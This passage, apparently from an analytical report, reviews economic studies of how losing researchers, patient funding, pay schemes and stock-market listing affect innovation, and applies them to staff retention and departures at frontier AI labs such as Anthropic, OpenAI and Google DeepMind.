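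Only about 12% of the co-authors worked at the dead scientist's institution, so the employer bore little of this indirect loss. An 8% loss for each of 47 co-authors adds up to the output of nearly four average co-authors, and the employer's share would have been about half of one co-author's output. At a frontier AI lab, most of a researcher's collaborators work for the same company, so it would bear most of any similar loss.

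### Inventors who lost a teammate

Rajan and Zingales's assistants were more valuable to each other than to strangers because they had learned to work together. In *Team-specific capital and innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell measured how much this kind of know-how is worth to inventors. They combined American patents with tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of the dead inventors with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

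Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned about $7,000 (4%) a year less than they otherwise would have. They also produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Both losses grew gradually, partly because a new invention can take years to patent and inventors keep earning from their earlier work.

The tax records do not give causes of death, so colleagues may have expected some of the deaths. The results changed little when the researchers left out inventors who had ever claimed a tax deduction for high medical costs.

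Further comparisons suggest that the survivors had lost team-specific capital. Inventors at the same company who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor suffered no similar loss, so disruption at the company was not the main cause. The survivors' other co-inventors, who had not patented with the dead inventor themselves, also suffered no similar loss. Survivors who had often worked with the dead inventor lost more. The measured loss was much smaller when the researchers counted only patents that the survivors had produced without that inventor.

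Jaravel and colleagues found more support for the idea that a partnership becomes more valuable as two people complete more projects together than for the idea that some pairs suit each other from the start. An employer therefore cannot replace a lost partner just by hiring someone equally able, because the new pair has to build up experience of working together.

Having worked closely with the lost colleague mattered much more for these inventors than for the life scientists. Many of the scientists ran their own laboratories and drew on a distant colleague's ideas, whereas the inventors had lost someone they invented with. Researchers who run large training jobs together are probably more like the inventors.

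The article's estimates describe productive inventors who work in teams, who are also the people a lab would most want to keep. Its claim that the result holds for the typical inventor is too broad. The survivors had applied for about 12 patents on average, compared with 2.3 for all inventors in the data, because people with many partners are more likely to lose one.

### Dismissals from German universities

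A law of 7 April 1933 allowed the Nazi government to remove Jewish and politically unwelcome staff from German universities. According to Clarivate, the government dismissed more than 1,000 scientists between 1933 and 1940. The University of Göttingen lost the physicist Max Born and the mathematicians Richard Courant and Emmy Noether, while some departments lost nobody.

Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all the German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared professors who stayed in departments that had lost colleagues with professors whose departments had lost few or none. He found no evidence that losing colleagues, even very good ones, made the professors who stayed publish less.

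By contrast, losing a co-author of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to Jaravel and colleagues, who cite a later version of Waldinger's work. Waldinger's data end about five years after the first dismissals, so he could have missed an effect that took longer to appear. But the data were good enough to detect the harm from losing a co-author, so he probably would have noticed a comparable effect from losing other colleagues.

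Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that the quality of local professors did matter a great deal for doctoral students' later success. It attributed this to students not yet having a professional network outside their own university.

Even if the remaining professors work as well as before, a department also loses the work of those who have gone and may find it harder to recruit. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing a tenth of the scientists reduced a department's output by more than losing a tenth of the buildings, and the damage lasted longer. Losing stars was especially harmful because they had attracted other successful scientists. At an AI lab, losing people may matter less relative to losing equipment, because the computing equipment costs far more than a physics building did in the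 1930s.

### Scientists who change institutions

Chandra and Xu (2024), in *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the value of a good institution. They collected 563,702 papers published in 15 leading journals between 1945 and 2023, and credited each to its first author, who usually did most of the work, and its last author, who usually led the laboratory. They then compared scientists' output before and after a move, and tested whether it changed more when the new institution was much stronger or weaker than the old one.

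They attributed 40% to 50% of the difference in productivity between institutions to the institutions themselves. If scientists at one university produce 40% more on average than scientists at another, someone who moves from the weaker university to the stronger could expect to produce roughly 16% to 20% more. The rest of the gap comes from the stronger university employing people who are more productive.

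Harvard Kennedy School later reported an estimate of 50% to 60% and described it as the share of a scientist's output that is due to the institution. The method measures only how much of the difference in scientists' output between institutions is due to the institutions themselves. A scientist who moved to an equally productive university would not be expected to produce more or less.

The presence of star researchers explained 20% to 25% of the institutions' effect, or about 3 to 5 percentage points of the gain in the example. Research spending was only weakly related to how much an institution helped its scientists. Productive researchers at other institutions in the same city made no difference.

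However, scientists choose when to move, and institutions choose whom to hire. The method can show whether movers' published output was already rising, but a university may hire someone for promising unpublished work. This might help explain why scientists gained more by moving to a better institution than they lost by moving to a worse one. If the institution were the only cause, the gains and losses should be about equal. The losses may also be smaller because people who leave a strong institution take useful skills and contacts with them.

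### Why the two studies disagree about colleagues

The professors Waldinger studied lost colleagues but kept their students, equipment and university's reputation, whereas the scientists Chandra and Xu studied changed all of these at once. Multiplying the stars' share by the institutions' share suggests that stars account for only about a tenth of the productivity gap between institutions. The two findings therefore differ only in whether stars have no effect or a fairly small one.

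The studies also measured people at different career stages. Waldinger's main result concerns established professors, while the first author of a modern biology paper is often a doctoral student or has recently finished a doctorate. Waldinger's finding that students depended on local professors is therefore consistent with Chandra and Xu's result.

Some of the gain from moving may also come from new co-authors. Waldinger and Azoulay both found that losing a co-author was harmful, and a scientist who joins a strong institution can find new ones there. Differences in period and subject could matter too, since a mathematician in the 1930s needed less from a department than a biologist who shares expensive equipment does.

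When a lab decides how much to pay to keep a famous researcher, the number of people who work directly with that researcher probably matters more than the number who work in the same building. New recruits may be an exception, because they are still learning whom to ask for help.

### Young firms whose founder died

The largest losses in these studies occurred at very small companies. Becker and Hvide compared Norwegian firms whose founder had died with similar firms started in the same year. Their early study covered 341 deaths. Two years after the death, survival rates were 20% lower. After four years, sales were about 60% lower on average, according to the University of Warwick, and the firms had about 17% fewer jobs.

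They later studied a larger sample of 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015, according to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*. They defined founders as people who owned at least a tenth of the firm at the start, and about 1,500 of these founders had died. The death of a founder who managed the firm did more harm than the death of a manager who had not founded it. Any firm may struggle to replace a manager at short notice, so the extra harm suggests that founders had something their successors lacked.

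VoxEU's *Do entrepreneurs matter* notes that the effect depended on how well a firm was doing. Weaker firms became more likely to close, while stronger ones grew more slowly.

At least three quarters of the firms in the early study had four or fewer employees in their first year, so the founder may have been the main salesperson and the only one who knew the customers. A lab with thousands of employees should be much less vulnerable, though a new one with a dozen researchers might not be.

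### Newcomers in the dead scientist's field

Losing a leading scientist can make room for new ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. About two fifths of the deaths were sudden, and most of the others followed a long illness.

The researchers defined 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, using software that groups papers by topic. A typical subfield contained about 60 papers when the scientist died. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

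Papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the earlier papers, so a modest rise among the others was enough to offset their decline within five years.

The increase was greatest among the papers that other scientists later cited most:

| Later citations, compared with papers from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
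|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 3% fewer (not significant) |
| Second quarter | 1% more (not significant) |
| Third quarter | 3% more (not significant) |
| Top 25% to top 5% | 13% more |
| Top 5% to top 1% | 26% more |
| Top 1% | 38% more |

Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central problems but drew on different and more recent research. Their papers added new approaches but usually didn't overturn the old ones.

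Few of the stars had been in a position to keep these people out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a committee that judged grant applications, and another three had edited journals. The researchers thought outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. In support of this, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a heavily cited star, but by about 4% after that of a less cited one.

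A star's allies could still discourage newcomers afterwards. In the subfields of the most cited stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on grant committees, but did not rise where more of them had. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because the two groups of subfields may have differed in other ways. If the same thing happens in companies, replacing a long-serving head with a close deputy may do little to help people with different ideas.

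In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their dominant position "a bit too long". The results support March's view that newcomers can improve what a group knows, but don't show that the subfields were better off overall. The researchers excluded the star's own papers from their counts, both before and after the death, so the figures omit the most direct loss.

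The newcomers also mostly helped the field rather than the star's former employer. At an AI lab, the equivalent of these newcomers might be a team that gets enough computing power to test a rival approach, which managers could provide without losing anyone. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their findings to fields such as particle physics, where costly equipment leads researchers to work in a few very large teams. Frontier AI has a similar structure, so outsiders may be unable to enter even after a leading figure has gone.

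### When the person joins a competitor

When a researcher moves to a competitor, the competitor gains their skills, whereas a death takes those skills away from everyone. If two labs each produce 100 units of work and a researcher responsible for 5 of them dies, the labs produce 95 and 100. If the researcher instead joins the other lab and works equally well there, the labs produce 95 and 105, and the gap is 10 units rather than 5. The first lab's output falls by the same amount either way, but a lab that wants to be at the frontier also has to care about its competitor's output. When John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, for example, a direct competitor gained his skills.

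The German dismissals were partly a transfer of this kind, since many of the scientists went to the United States and England. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton attracted many of those who fled Göttingen and other universities, according to Undark's *A Math Lesson From Hitler’s Germany*. Waldinger's estimates of the effect on German professors do not include what the scientists' new colleagues gained.

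Competitors can gain more by hiring several people who already work well together than by hiring individuals. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt. Inventors who had depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But past collaborators often moved to a new company together, and those who did became more productive. Team-specific capital can therefore survive a change of employer if the team stays together, whereas it is lost when a partner dies.

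A resignation might harm the colleagues left behind less than a death would, because they can sometimes keep working with the person who left. Jaravel and colleagues looked at teams that applied for a patent in 2002 and at their members' other patents over the surrounding ten years. Even when a different company or institution owned the other patent, there was a 22% chance that it included another member of the same team. Researchers at competing AI labs have much less freedom to work together, since their employers keep important methods secret. Losing a teammate to a competitor may therefore harm the people who remain nearly as much as a teammate's death.

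A departing researcher may also know which experiments failed and which the lab plans to try next. That knowledge could save a competitor months of work. None of the studies of deaths includes this kind of loss to the original lab.

Competitors also have reason to recruit the people who would help them most, so the average effect of a death may understate the harm from losing someone to one of them. But someone who resigns can usually hand over unfinished work, and may already have lost interest in it. The employer can also make a counter-offer or start looking for a successor.

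Unlike accidental deaths, resignations can spread. When a respected researcher leaves for a competitor, colleagues may conclude that the competitor has better prospects and follow. Economists who study sudden deaths deliberately exclude departures that happen because people expect trouble, so their estimates cannot show how often colleagues follow.

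## Experiments on patient funding, pay and stock-market listing

An organisation can choose how long to wait for results, how to pay its staff and whether to sell shares to the public. Three studies measured how these choices affect people's willingness to try new approaches. Only one assigned people to conditions at random, while the other two depended on finding a fair comparison group.

### Patient funding for biologists

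In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. It worked within four years, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. He later wrote that if it had failed, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly.

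In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether scientists do more work of this kind when early failure has milder consequences. They compared NIH funding with that of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit. A standard NIH grant pays for one project, typically for three to five years, and a scientist without results may not get another. HHMI appoints individual scientists, usually for five years at first, and lets them change projects at any time. The renewal application includes only five papers, so publishing many minor papers brings no advantage. Scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of money while they look for other funders.

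HHMI was patient in practice as well as in its stated policy. About 16% of the scientists lost their posts at the first review, and 28% of those who remained lost them at the second. Publishing more made renewal more likely at the second review but had no measurable effect at the first.

The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The researchers had no list of the candidates HHMI had narrowly rejected, so they compared the appointees with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prize winners worked in the same fields, and similar juries had picked them for their promise, but their prizes were small and they still depended on NIH grants.

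The average HHMI scientist had already published 8.5 papers among the most cited 1% in the life sciences before the comparison began, against 3.7 for the average prizewinner. To account for this gap, the researchers estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier papers, funding, field and personal details. They dropped four HHMI scientists who had no comparable prizewinner and 45 prizewinners whom HHMI would almost certainly not have chosen. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI scientists. A prizewinner with an estimated 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments.

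| Papers, by later citations | HHMI scientists' output, relative to similar prizewinners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Top 25% | 31% more |
| Top 5% | 55% more |
| Top 1% | 97% more |
| Bottom 25% | 17% more (not significant) |

The gain was largest among the most influential papers, as we would expect if the scientists were taking more risks. Its size is uncertain, with a plausible range for the top 1% of about 23% to more than 200%. HHMI scientists also moved further from their old subjects and worked on newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited them.

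For three years after the appointments, the two groups published at almost the same rate. HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. Evaluators at the end of year three would have concluded that the more patient funding had achieved nothing.

The evidence that HHMI scientists also failed more often is weaker. Azoulay and colleagues counted "flops", papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that HHMI scientists had roughly a third more flops. But by the same methods, HHMI scientists also published about 25% more papers in total, so the share that flopped rose only slightly. Failed experiments often produce no paper, which makes this kind of failure hard to count.

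The most obvious alternative explanation is money. HHMI gave its scientists generous research budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. More money alone would not explain why they changed subjects, but it could explain some of their extra output. Prestige probably matters less, since an HHMI appointment has only a modest effect on citations of a scientist's earlier papers. The jury may also have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do something new. Adventurous scientists could not apply on their own, because universities nominate the candidates, but adventurous students could seek out HHMI laboratories.

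The researchers were cautious about extending the scheme because HHMI selects only exceptional scientists and its reviews take a lot of other eminent scientists' time. Patient funding might achieve less with ordinary researchers and hurried reviewers.

### A lemonade stand with five kinds of pay

A laboratory experiment can avoid the selection problem, but it is much less like real research. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, asked people to run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period, participants chose a location, a price, a colour, and the amounts of lemon and sugar, from more than six million possible combinations. They then saw their profit and one piece of customer feedback.

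A letter from the previous manager recommended selling strong, expensive green lemonade in the business district. The manager admitted never having tried another location. Participants could earn a little more by adjusting this recipe, but the best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade near the school. Someone who moved to the school without changing at least two other things would earn less than before, so the best strategy looked worse at first.

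Ederer and Manso randomly assigned 293 people to five kinds of pay:

| Pay | People | Early choices away from the business district | Finished at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11 to 20 only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with possible dismissal after period 10 | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with possible dismissal and severance pay | 78 | 59% | 65% |

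People who shared in profits from the beginning mostly adjusted the old recipe, because every failed experiment cost them money. Those on a fixed wage could experiment freely but had little reason to be careful. They spent less time on each decision, and many kept poor records of what they had tried. People who shared only in later profits did best, with an average profit of 111 francs (the experiment's currency) per period, against 102 for the fixed-wage group and 96 for those who shared in all profits. They also cost less to pay.

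They also took as much care in the first ten periods, when they earned nothing, as those who were already earning a share. They had a reason to work even before they were paid, because what they learned early would increase their later income.

The threat of dismissal removed most of this benefit. In the last two groups, the experiment ended early for anyone who earned less than 800 francs in the first ten periods. Participants could reach that sum with the old recipe, so sticking with it was the safest way to keep the job. Ederer and Manso acknowledged that the result depended on where they set the threshold. If the old recipe had not been good enough to pass, the threat might have encouraged people to look for a better one.

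Severance pay of 250 francs seemed to offset some of the harm from the threat of dismissal, but this is less certain. The final locations in the table exclude the people who were dismissed, who made up 18% of those without severance pay and 27% of those with it. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at their choices after ten periods, severance pay no longer made a statistically significant difference, but the threat of dismissal still did harm.

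Participants might also have taken an unusual pay scheme as a hint that they should explore. To test this, the researchers showed another 70 people two of the schemes and let a die roll decide which one applied. Of those paid only for later profits, 69% finished at the school, compared with 39% of those who shared in all profits.

A smaller experiment tested when an employer should want people to explore. Thirty people chose between a familiar mountain, which had a 50% chance of yielding gold in each of two periods, and an unfamiliar one, which would yield gold either every time or never. When the unfamiliar mountain had a 35% chance of yielding gold, 24 of the 30 tried it first if their pay depended only on the second period, but only nine did if it depended on both. Delayed pay slightly raised the employer's expected profit, from 87 to 91. When the chance was only 5%, delayed pay reduced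 the profit from 76 to 59, mainly because more than half of the participants did nothing in the first period. Tolerating early failure is therefore a poor policy when the new approach is very unlikely to work.

The lemonade experiment has the same limitation. Its designers knew that a better strategy existed and made it possible to find within 20 attempts. Participants earned an average of $24, including a fee for turning up, and could not leave to use what they had learned at a competing stand. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a plan to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, but it was still in progress in March 2026.

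### Companies that listed and companies that withdrew

A stock-market listing can change both the money available for research and the pressure on the people who manage it. In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg gave this pressure as a reason to keep Facebook private, saying that a fluctuating share price would make it harder to take big risks. Comparing a company's work before and after listing would exaggerate the effect of listing, because companies may choose to list when their research is at its best. In a dataset of nearly 2,000 technology companies, patent quality began to fall two years before the listing.

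*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) avoids this problem by using stock-market movements as a natural experiment. A company that wants to list in the United States first files its plans with the regulator, then spends some weeks finding out what investors will pay. If share prices fall during that time, the company is more likely to withdraw and stay private. Two similar companies might file in the same year, one shortly before the market rises and the other shortly before it falls. The market's direction affects how likely each company is to list, but has little to do with the quality of its research.

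To estimate the effect of listing, Bernstein used the change in the NASDAQ, a share index with many technology companies, over the two months after each company filed to list. He measured the quality of each company's patents by how often later patents cited them. Over the five years after filing, quality fell by about 40% in companies that listed, relative to those that stayed private, while the number of patents did not change. In an early draft, Bernstein (2011) put the fall at 50%.

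*Innovator's Dilemma* (Bernstein, 2017) attributes the decline to two sources. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company that had listed, and many of those who left started new companies. The quality of patents by inventors who stayed also fell by 48%. The listed companies recruited many new inventors, but the recruits' patents were only about as good as those of the inventors who had stayed.

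In 2004 Google warned investors that it might struggle to keep its senior staff after listing, because many of them had fully vested their initial share options. Bernstein could not tell whether people left because of the money or because they disliked working for a larger, more commercial company.

Listed companies also bought much more outside technology. About 30% of their patents over the five years came from companies they had acquired, and these were better than the patents they produced themselves. The acquisitions therefore replaced some of the lost research, but the companies had to pay for them.

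Bernstein thought pressure on managers was the most likely reason for the fall in quality. The fall was larger at companies where the chief executive did not also chair the board and so was probably easier to dismiss. But companies that combine the two jobs may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of listed and private companies. He found less support for the idea that companies had moved money from research to selling products, since quality also fell at the largest companies and at software companies, whose products are relatively cheap to bring to market.

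The main result is also open to the objection that a falling market might have damaged a company's research directly, whether or not it listed. Almost a third of the listings that companies abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were in 2000, when the dotcom bubble collapsed, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). Bernstein compared companies that had filed in the same year, and found that two-month market movements at other times did not predict the quality of their later patents. These checks weaken the objection, but the companies that withdrew in 2000 still strongly influence the result.

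Another study, in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, found that companies introduced more innovations after listing but less groundbreaking ones, according to *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015). Its finding on quantity differs from Bernstein's, but both studies found that the work became more cautious.

### From many small projects to a few very large ones

In all three studies, people explored less when they could lose money or their jobs over poor early results, although Bernstein inferred the pressure on managers from indirect evidence. Two of the studies also show that the volume of work is a bad measure of exploration. HHMI scientists' total output rose much less than their output of outstanding papers, and listed companies produced as many patents as before while the quality fell. A frontier AI lab that counted experiments or new products could easily miss a similar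 change in exploration.

But patience is much less risky for an organisation that can fund many projects. If each unusual project has a 10% chance of a major success, a funder that supports 70 independent projects has less than a 0.1% chance of getting no major successes. A lab that can afford only three has a 73% chance of getting none, and it may then have no money for a fourth. HHMI could wait for its few great successes because no single biologist's failure threatened the institute.

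A frontier lab also has less time. HHMI's advantage took four or five years to appear, and a lab that fell behind for that long would probably lose its customers and many of its researchers before it saw any benefit. Delayed pay only attracts people who expect the lab to do well and to still be there when it does.

The case against listing is harder to apply because Bernstein's companies could carry on without the stock market when conditions turned against them, while a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power may not be able to. Staying private would not protect a lab's research if it could no longer afford to train models. Patent citations would also be a poor way to measure whether listing had harmed AI labs, because the labs are so secretive.

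The findings apply more naturally to the small experiments that come before a large training run than to the run itself. A lab could give researchers several years and a modest supply of chips to test unfamiliar ideas, and judge the large run much more strictly. Kelly did something similar at Bell Labs when he set a timetable for development but not for research. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so at some point the lab still has to risk a lot of money on a large run. If that run is going badly after two months, managers must decide whether to stop it or spend several hundred million dollars more, and nobody in these studies faced a choice like that.

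## Personnel data on who stays at AI labs and who leaves

The harm that departures do to an AI lab depends on how often people leave and who they are. Most public figures on departure rates come from companies that collect online career profiles. The best known are from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million people and uses the data to help the startups it funds recruit.

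SignalFire calculated the share of each company's hires who were still there at the end of their second year, counting only people who had joined at least two years earlier. Converting these two-year rates to yearly ones makes them easier to compare with other figures. If 80% stay for two years and the same proportion leaves each year, the share staying for one year is the square root of 0.80, or about 0.894, so about 11% leave each year.

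| Company | Still there after two years | Leave each year | Still there after four years, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 45% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 41% |

The retention gap between Anthropic and OpenAI grows from 13 points after two years to 19 after four. The four-year figures are only projections, because more people may leave once their shares have fully vested.

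Press accounts defined the group differently. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, applied the 80% figure to employees "hired over the last two years", which would include someone who had joined the week before. A lab that hired at a steady pace and lost 11% of its recruits a year would still employ about 90% of those hired over two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* described people hired between 2021 and early 2023, which is closer to SignalFire's definition.

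That group was small at Anthropic. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that the company had only 85 employees at the start of 2023. If SignalFire's figure covers 100 to 150 people, Anthropic's lead over DeepMind amounts to two or three people. Its lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance.

None of these rates is extraordinary. The Silicon Valley startups in the Stanford study lost an average of 13% of their staff a year in the early 1990s. SignalFire (2026) gave no new retention rates for individual labs, but reported turnover of about 9% for engineers at twelve large technology companies, including Meta. That figure includes both new and long-serving engineers, and new recruits generally leave at higher rates.

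The 2025 figures also fit poorly with the idea that the lab with the best retention will lead. OpenAI kept fewer of its recruits than DeepMind, yet it launched ChatGPT and led the field in 2023. Three labs are too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

### Arrivals and departures

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies in August 2026. Zeki counted research scientists, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, and left out managers, executives, interns and people in non-technical jobs. Its figures are therefore more useful than SignalFire's to a lab that wants to understand its researchers.

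Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people hired in a period divided by the number who left. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

These numbers depend heavily on how fast each lab is growing, so they are not a reliable ranking of how well the labs keep people. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. The first grows to 200 by hiring 110 people, so it has 11 hires per departure. The second grows to 110 by hiring 20, so it has 2 hires per departure, even though researchers at both labs are equally likely to leave.

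| Growth in the year | Ratio if 5% leave | Ratio if 10% leave | Ratio if 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 11 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 21 | 11 | 6 |

A lab that doubles in size while losing 20% of its staff has twice as many hires per departure as one that grows by 10% while losing 5%. SignalFire itself cautioned against expecting Meta and Google to grow as fast as young labs, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

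Zeki's growth estimates allow a rough correction for how fast each lab is growing. Annual departures per 100 staff equal the percentage growth divided by one less than the ratio of hires to departures. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year, so a ratio of 22 implies about 7 departures a year for every 100 people employed at the start of the year. OpenAI's grew by about 97%, which implies about 21 departures. Neither number is precise, because the calculation combines growth over several years with ratios for 2025 alone. But Anthropic still retains staff much better than OpenAI, as it did in SignalFire's data, and here the difference in growth cannot explain the gap.

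The fall in DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures, from 12 to 2, is harder to interpret. Its staff grew by about 27% a year. At that rate, a ratio of 12 implies 2 to 3 departures a year per 100 staff, and a ratio of 2 implies 27. DeepMind had probably slowed its hiring by 2026, which would put the true figure below 27. If 12% of its researchers were leaving each year, as SignalFire's data suggest for its staff as a whole, a ratio of 2 would mean the lab was still growing by 12% a year.

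The starting point may also be unusual, because Google Brain merged with DeepMind in the quarter when Zeki found the ratio of 12. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as arrivals, the later fall looks much steeper than it was. Nolan does not explain how Zeki counted them.

Growth distorts estimates of how long people have worked at a lab even more. In November 2026 the investor Paul Kedrosky put the median at Anthropic at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. Rapid hiring alone could explain such a short median. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a study by the company, reported that Anthropic had tripled in size in a year. If a company grows steadily at that pace and nobody leaves, half the staff will have been there for less than about seven and a half months. If 11% left each year, the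 median would fall by less than a month.

### Where DeepMind's researchers went

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. So at least 60% joined a company that trains competing models.

SignalFire had found a similar movement towards Anthropic a year earlier. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to do the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven. If these are plain counts of moves, the labs' different sizes explain part of the imbalance. During 2023 OpenAI grew to 770 employees and Anthropic to 300, according to Pasricha. At those sizes, about 2.6 people would have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way, even if staff at both were equally keen to move. Adjusting for this reduces the ratio from eight to about three. Anthropic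 was also growing faster, so it had more vacancies for its size.

Zeki estimated that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Its share would have fallen by as much if it had hired the same number of people while total hiring in the region grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, so DeepMind did not necessarily hire fewer people there.

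DeepMind probably gained specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text) over the past year, although Zeki reported a net loss. In Zeki's data, these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left. The newcomers may have had less experience.

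The AlphaFold team lost about as many people as an ordinary group of DeepMind employees would have. Zeki counted 29 authors on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, the version of the protein system that led to the Nobel Prize, and found that 13 had left DeepMind. Nolan calls these losses heavy, but at the rate in SignalFire's data, DeepMind would lose about 46% of any group in five years, or about 13 of 29 people. Those who left did include John Jumper, who had led the work.

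Counting who remains can also hide the break-up of a team. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the paper's authors to other projects during the previous year, as Nolan notes. These people count as retained, but when people stop working together, even at the same employer, they may lose much of the team-specific capital that Jaravel and colleagues measured among inventors.

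### Companies' positions in the network of moves

Testing whether hiring patterns predict a company's results requires data on many more companies than the few frontier labs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between publicly listed companies from 2010 to 2022, with separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

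They classed a job as AI work if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and counted a move as an AI move if the person was leaving such a job. They then scored each company with PageRank, a method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. Each company passes on 85% of its score to the companies its leavers join, in proportion to how many join each. If a company with a score of 100 loses five AI workers, four to one company and one to another, it adds 68 to the first company's score and 17 to the second's. A company therefore scores well by hiring from high-scoring companies.

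AI hiring became more concentrated, with the tenth of companies that hired the most receiving 55.8% of job moves in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But leading companies often lost their positions. In the United States, more than a quarter of the companies in the top tenth by PageRank dropped out of it each year, compared with fewer than a tenth in the network for other kinds of work.

Li and colleagues then compared each company with itself in other years, adjusting for its assets, cash and staff numbers. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large improvement, its enterprise value (roughly the cost of buying the whole company, including its debts) was about 2.3% higher the following year. Its earnings were about 1.3% higher, but this result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

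They also compared each company that had climbed sharply in the rankings with a similar one that had not. Over the next few years, the climbers' value was about 10% higher on average (plausible range about 1% to 21%). Their revenue grew too, but the evidence of higher profits was inconclusive.

A company's place in the network thus predicts its market value modestly and its earnings weakly. This does not show that hiring from the right places made these companies more valuable because, as Li and colleagues accept, good prospects may attract both staff and investors.

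The study is even less informative about retention. PageRank depends on whom a company hires, and losing people does not directly lower the company's score, so one that replaced half its staff every year could still rank near the top. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they were not publicly listed, and DeepMind's staff count as Alphabet's. Few of the people in these records are likely to have trained a large model, since the 213 terms include "virtual reality" and "logistic regression", a statistical method much older than modern AI, and Walmart and General Motors were among the ten highest-ranked American companies in 2022.

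### What career profiles leave out

*Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (2025) explains that profile data are poorly suited to predicting departures because people write their own profiles, can change them later and often update them some time after they move. Li and colleagues had records up to 2024 but stopped at 2022 because coverage of moves worsened after that. Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, only partway through the last quarter it reported. Nolan's 2025 article reports that DeepMind has paid some researchers to stay away from competitors for six to twelve months. These researchers may keep listing DeepMind as their employer, so their departures may be especially slow to appear.

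It is also hard to tell from a profile who is a researcher. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) tried six ways of identifying machine-learning researchers among the 440 LinkedIn profiles of the French lab Mistral AI. The strictest found 32 and the loosest 100. A retention rate for "researchers" could therefore depend a good deal on the method used to identify them.

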